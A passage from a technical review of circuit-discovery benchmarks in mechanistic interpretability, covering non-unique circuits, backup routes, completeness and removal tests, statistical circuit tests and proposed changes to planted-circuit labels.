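Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 ACDC circuits from Pythia models, and their results suggest a milder kind of non-uniqueness. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges found in at least one of them. Even between runs on tokens of similar frequency, overlap averaged 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest. It was slightly lower, by 0.013 to 0.032, between runs on tokens of different frequencies.

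We can convert these figures into benchmark scores. Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, which is 0.56 in the largest model. If we used the circuit from one run as the label and graded the other against it, a good circuit would get a precision and recall of about 56%.

The edges that differed were mostly interchangeable. Across the five models, adding edges found at only one token frequency improved performance at other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as it did at that frequency. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three runs, but 85% to 100% of the heads' known copying mechanism appeared in every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery algorithms draw from a class of equivalent circuits. On this evidence, those circuits look like variations on one mechanism rather than separate mechanisms.

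They also show why researchers might miss the variation. Measured accuracy rises by up to 85 percentage points when an evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected edges. InterpBench's own evaluator also keeps all of these edges.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested uniqueness among single neurons. He used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

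Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such pairs seemed more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and treats the pattern as exploratory.

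Simple arithmetic could explain why some groups of neurons contain several separate subsets that work and others seem to contain only one. Suppose each of 12 neurons moves the lead by 1 logit. If the right answer leads by 3, any four neurons can reverse it, so the group contains three separate subsets that work. If it leads by 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and the group is too small for two separate subsets of eight. The second group's subset therefore looks unique, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases. This is a reasonable model of the effects Yavuz measured, which were roughly additive. His subsets can also change an answer without necessarily being able to compute it.

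### One mechanism or a class of circuits?

One view is that ground truth means the mechanism the model actually uses. In any given run, every component writes a definite value, which either affects the answer or doesn't. Another set of edges might do the job in isolation, but that would be a fact about a different network, one with the remaining edges removed. Compiled Tracr models support this view because everything outside the circuit is zero, so there is no other mechanism to find. If a trained model has an active duplicate, the right label under this view includes both routes.

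Perfect IIA and high faithfulness can't identify that list, as Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings show. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either. They suggest a stricter standard from causal abstraction theory, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify leaving any component out. SIIT's strictness loss is a step toward this standard because it tests the components that the label omits.

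The opposing view is that ground truth is a class of circuits, and that a method succeeds if it returns any member. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard each discovered circuit as one valid realization among many. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, noting that an explanation may only need to let us predict and control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but make the same predictions.

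This view explains why repeated runs of ACDC can disagree without any of them failing. Its weakness is that the class depends on the test, so changing the ablation, the accuracy threshold or the model's confidence changes which circuits belong. The class can also include a dormant backup, which the mechanism view excludes from the answer.

How the methods score on the 100-edge model depends on which of the two views we take. Suppose the 5 unlabelled edges are active in normal runs, and either those 5 or the 10 planted edges are sufficient alone. If ground truth is the mechanism in use, only the method that returned all 15 edges is fully correct. If ground truth is a class of sufficient circuits, either set alone is fully correct, and a benchmark that rewards small circuits would give a lower score to the method that found both.

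## How can a label be tested for hidden backup routes?

A benchmark designer needs to know which unlabelled routes a model contains, whether ground truth means the mechanism the model uses or a class of sufficient circuits. Several tests can help find these routes, ranging in compute from a single ablation to a repeat of the whole circuit search. Each misses at least one kind of backup, so a careful check needs more than one test.

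### Ablating everything outside the label, or everything inside it

The simplest test is to ablate all the components outside the label at once and see whether the model still does the task. This takes one extra run per input, so designers can easily repeat it, replacing the activations with zeros, averages or values from another input. If the model fails, comparing the three results helps to distinguish missing information from missing constants and out-of-range activations, as with the InterpBench models.

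Ablating several components together can reveal backup routes that ablating them one at a time does not. When Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer after the first from GPT-2 small, performance on the IOI task fell only slightly. When they removed all of those layers together, the model could no longer do the task.

However, this test cannot detect a complete duplicate of the circuit or a dormant backup, because it switches off everything outside the labelled circuit. To find those, we ablate the labelled circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model still answers correctly, it has another route. We can then tell whether that route is an active duplicate or a dormant backup by repeating the ablation with the outside components held at their normal values.

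Researchers already use circuit removal to check discovered circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) removed circuits for seven behaviours in GPT-2 small and scored the output on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means as much change as cutting every edge. Removing circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, out of roughly 32,000, left scores between −0.05 and 0.04. The remaining edges therefore could not do the task, though this may be partly because some removed edges carry information that any route would need. Khadka tested random circuits only by running them alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage removing a random set of edges would do.

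Each test also catches errors that the other misses. Chen and colleagues show that a circuit can preserve the model's behaviour with only one input to each OR gate. A circuit can pass the removal test with only one input to each AND gate, because removing that input is enough to break the gate. A label that omits one input to an AND gate would pass the removal test but fail when we ablate everything outside it.

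### The completeness test

Both tests miss some backups. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion can detect them, because it compares the circuit C with the full model M after we remove the same components K from both. The incompleteness score is the gap in performance, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|. If K is empty, this comparison is the joint ablation test. If K is the whole circuit, the comparison is between an empty circuit and the model without the circuit, as in the removal test.

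Suppose a label lists two heads, E and P. E finds the right name and P copies it to the output, which gives that name a lead of 3 logits. An unlabelled head, B, also relies on E but copies the name only when P writes nothing.

| Components removed (K) | Lead in the circuit | Lead in the model | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E and P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

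Only the third row reveals B. Removing the whole circuit doesn't reveal it because that also removes E, which B needs. This could happen in a real model, since the backup name movers in GPT-2 small probably rely on the same earlier heads as the name movers.

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways to test their own circuit, which already included the backup name movers. The gaps were small for ten random subsets and for each class of heads. But a greedy search for the largest gap found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These subsets usually mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation. Testing only a few random subsets can therefore miss that a circuit is incomplete.

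They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 logits of the full model's performance, compared with 0.46 for their main circuit, so it looked more faithful. But tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Chen and colleagues therefore measure completeness only by removing the whole circuit, noting that a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. The number of subsets is hardly a problem for planted circuits. Designers could test every subset of InterpBench's program-derived circuits, which have about two components (four subsets) on average and ten (1,024 subsets) at most. Gupta and colleagues report the effect of ablating single labelled components in the whole model, but not in the isolated circuit, so their results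 can't be used to compare the two.

A related test can distinguish a labelled component that has a backup from one that does nothing. For each component v, Wang and colleagues look for a set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone. For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are on, removing one changes the output only if the other has already been removed. A component does not belong in the label if removing it never makes a large difference, whatever else we remove.

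### How many random subsets are enough?

An active duplicate may consist of several outside components that cover for one another while the labelled circuit keeps working. To expose it, we have to disturb those components together. If a backup shows only when all m of its components change, and each outside component has a 50% chance of being in a subset, one random subset exposes the backup with probability 2^(−m). The chance that at least one of n subsets does so is

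1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^n.

| Components that must change together (m) | 10 subsets | 100 subsets | 1,000 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 62% |

For a backup of ten components, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3,070 subsets. By the same arithmetic, the random-subset swaps in InterpBench's later training procedure would penalize such a backup in only about one draw in 1,024.

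Including each component with probability 90% would make large backups easier to find, because a subset would contain all ten components 35% of the time, and ten subsets would expose the backup about 99% of the time. But some faults show only when part of a group changes, as with nodes U and W, which cancelled each other in the 3x + 2 example. A subset contains exactly one of two components 50% of the time at a 50% rate, but only 18% of the time at a 90% rate. A mixture of rates would cover both cases better than either rate alone.

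Testing only subsets of components outside the labelled circuit cannot reveal a dormant backup, however many subsets are tested. The backup writes nothing on any input while the labelled circuit works, so swapping its output between inputs has no effect. The subsets have to include labelled components too.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

Removing a circuit can show that a backup exists, but not where it is. To locate the backup, researchers can run a discovery method such as ACDC or EAP-IG on the rest of the model. In Khadka's comparison on GPT-2 small, one ACDC search took between about 3,400 and 19,900 runs of the model. EAP-IG needs far fewer.

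Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tried this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using sentences that call for either a person or an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests "storm". They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in GPT-2 small and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit restored at least 85% of the difference in the model's preference between two such prompts.

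When Punzo and colleagues removed each circuit and ran EAP-IG again, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 most important edges, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. They conclude that these models have no strong, compact backup for the task, but caution that a backup might still involve a much larger set of edges or appear only with a different objective or dataset.

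Another of their results partly addresses the concern about diffuse backups. With the 20 connections disrupted and everything else intact, the models kept only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. If the effects add up, a duplicate that normally supplied 40% of the signal would have preserved about 40% of the difference, however many connections it used. General damage probably doesn't explain the drop, because disrupting other sets of 20 high-ranking connections left at least 58%.

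The study is less informative about backups that share an early step with the circuit. The link from the input to the first MLP layer was one of the most important connections, and disrupting it would disable any backup that reads the verb through that layer. The replacement values also came from ordinary prompts, so a backup that responds only to a missing signal might have stayed inactive.

A second search adds little when the removal test has already shown that almost nothing remains. It can add more when some of the remaining components suppress the answer, as in the backdoor study with planted adapter units, because the search can exclude them.

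### Statistical tests for a circuit

These tests leave the researcher to decide how large a gap or loss is too large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose statistical tests for three requirements:

- Preservation: the circuit alone should outperform the whole model on about half the inputs. It fails if its share of wins is significantly more than 0.1 away from one half.
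- Localization: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's score on each input should be independent of the original model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should usually matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The greater-than task asks for a later year, and the docstring task asks for the next variable name in Python documentation.

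| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but its appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing. Among the circuits that failed, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

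The contrast between compiled and discovered circuits is less clear than it looks in the table, because Shi and colleagues did not ablate every circuit the same way. They used zeros for the compiled and induction circuits, and values from altered prompts for the other three. The circuits that passed the localization test were exactly the ones ablated with zeros. Zeros can do more general damage, which makes it harder for the rest of the model to do the task.

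The tests also need care with planted models. The preservation test is very strict, because a circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every input would never outscore the model and so would fail. The localization test can be too lenient if the score only counts right answers. A model that is always right would then have a constant score, which is independent of everything, so it would pass even with a complete duplicate. A graded score such as the logit difference would avoid this. Passing the localization test also shows only that the researchers found no dependence, and they did not measure how often their tests miss one.

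Shi and colleagues also found that the amount of damage does not reliably indicate a circuit's quality. In the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's values with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This may be because replacing everything reproduces an ordinary run on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values mixes signals from two runs. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

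### Can an ablation create the route it detects?

Compensation seen after circuit removal may also be an artefact of the intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a model that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour under an intervention.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit turns on only when its input exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the models normally behave as before. They then changed internal activations to make the models switch between "he" and "she", or between singular and plural verbs. By turning the pathways off, they could see which of these output changes had depended on them.

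In the pronoun task, one type of intervention was trained to find the direction in a model's activations that changes the answer. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from the planted pathways. The objection is sound in principle, because an intervention can succeed through a route that the model never normally uses.

Liu and Chen also propose detecting this by restricting later MLP neurons to the range of values seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much the answer's lead shrinks. The score is the drop divided by a typical lead. If the lead falls from 3 logits to 0.5 and a typical lead is 4, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1. One exception was a specially restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the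 successes on verb agreement scored above 1.

The low rate is only partly reassuring. With the same cut-off, the check caught 80% to 94% of successes that depended on planted pathways when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. It did not cover attention heads or earlier token positions. The interventions did not include zero or mean ablation, so the 0.8% does not measure how often those ablations activate hidden pathways.

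The objection has a more direct answer when the label is planted. An ablation that inserts values unrelated to the current input cannot supply that input's answer. If a model still picks the right name across many sentences with its labelled circuit set to zero, the information must have come through the remaining components. The ablation may have activated the backup route, but the model's weights already contained it. This argument requires answers that vary correctly with the input, because a constant guess can also score well on some tasks.

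If the hidden route is a dormant backup, the label can still be true of normal runs. Failure after an ablation is weaker evidence that no backup exists than success is that one does, because the ablation may have damaged a backup that would otherwise have worked.

### Changes to training and labels

One remedy would be to make circuit removal part of training. A fourth loss could require the model to give every possible answer the same probability when the labelled components are missing:

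L_removal = Σ Loss( u, M(b) with the labelled components set to zero ), summed over inputs b,

where u is an equal probability for each answer. This would penalize duplicates, dormant backups that respond to zeros, and any path by which the token embedding alone reveals the answer. SIIT's three losses include nothing like it, and there appears to be no published planted model trained this way. Shilov and colleagues also set a region to zero during training, but for the opposite purpose of teaching the rest of the model to work without it.

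This would add another run and gradient calculation to each training step, plus a fourth weight to balance. The model could also learn to shut down a duplicate whenever the planted circuit is missing. It would then pass the removal test while still using the duplicate in normal runs. To catch this, designers would have to keep at least one type of ablation out of training and use it only for testing.

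Smaller models would leave less room for backups and make it possible to test every subset of the outside components, since five components have only 31 non-empty subsets. Gupta and colleagues trained some SIIT models with the same architecture as the compiled originals. They did this to compare them with ordinarily trained models, not to reduce backups. But a benchmark of such small models would give discovery methods fewer irrelevant components to reject, and Gupta and colleagues added spare heads partly to make their models more realistic.

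Training could also swap the signal on individual edges, which would support labels for where each component's output goes but require many more swaps. A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has eight heads and two MLP layers but 54 edges, even if we merge each head's inputs. Gupta and colleagues did not train InterpBench at a finer level than whole heads, but they suggest doing so in future work, for example with subspaces.

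The cheapest change is to the labels themselves. Instead of marking each component as right or wrong, a label could have three categories:

- required components, which a method should find;
- permitted components, such as sources of constants or interchangeable duplicates, which don't affect the score;
- backup components, which affect the answer only after an ablation and receive a separate score.

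The tests in this section could supply the categories for existing models without retraining them. The result would depend on the type of ablation, so the label's designers would have to state which type they used. A single AUROC could also no longer summarize a method's performance. Wang and colleagues already list the backup name movers as a separate class in their IOI circuit, but a benchmark that scores edges only as inside or outside the circuit loses this distinction.
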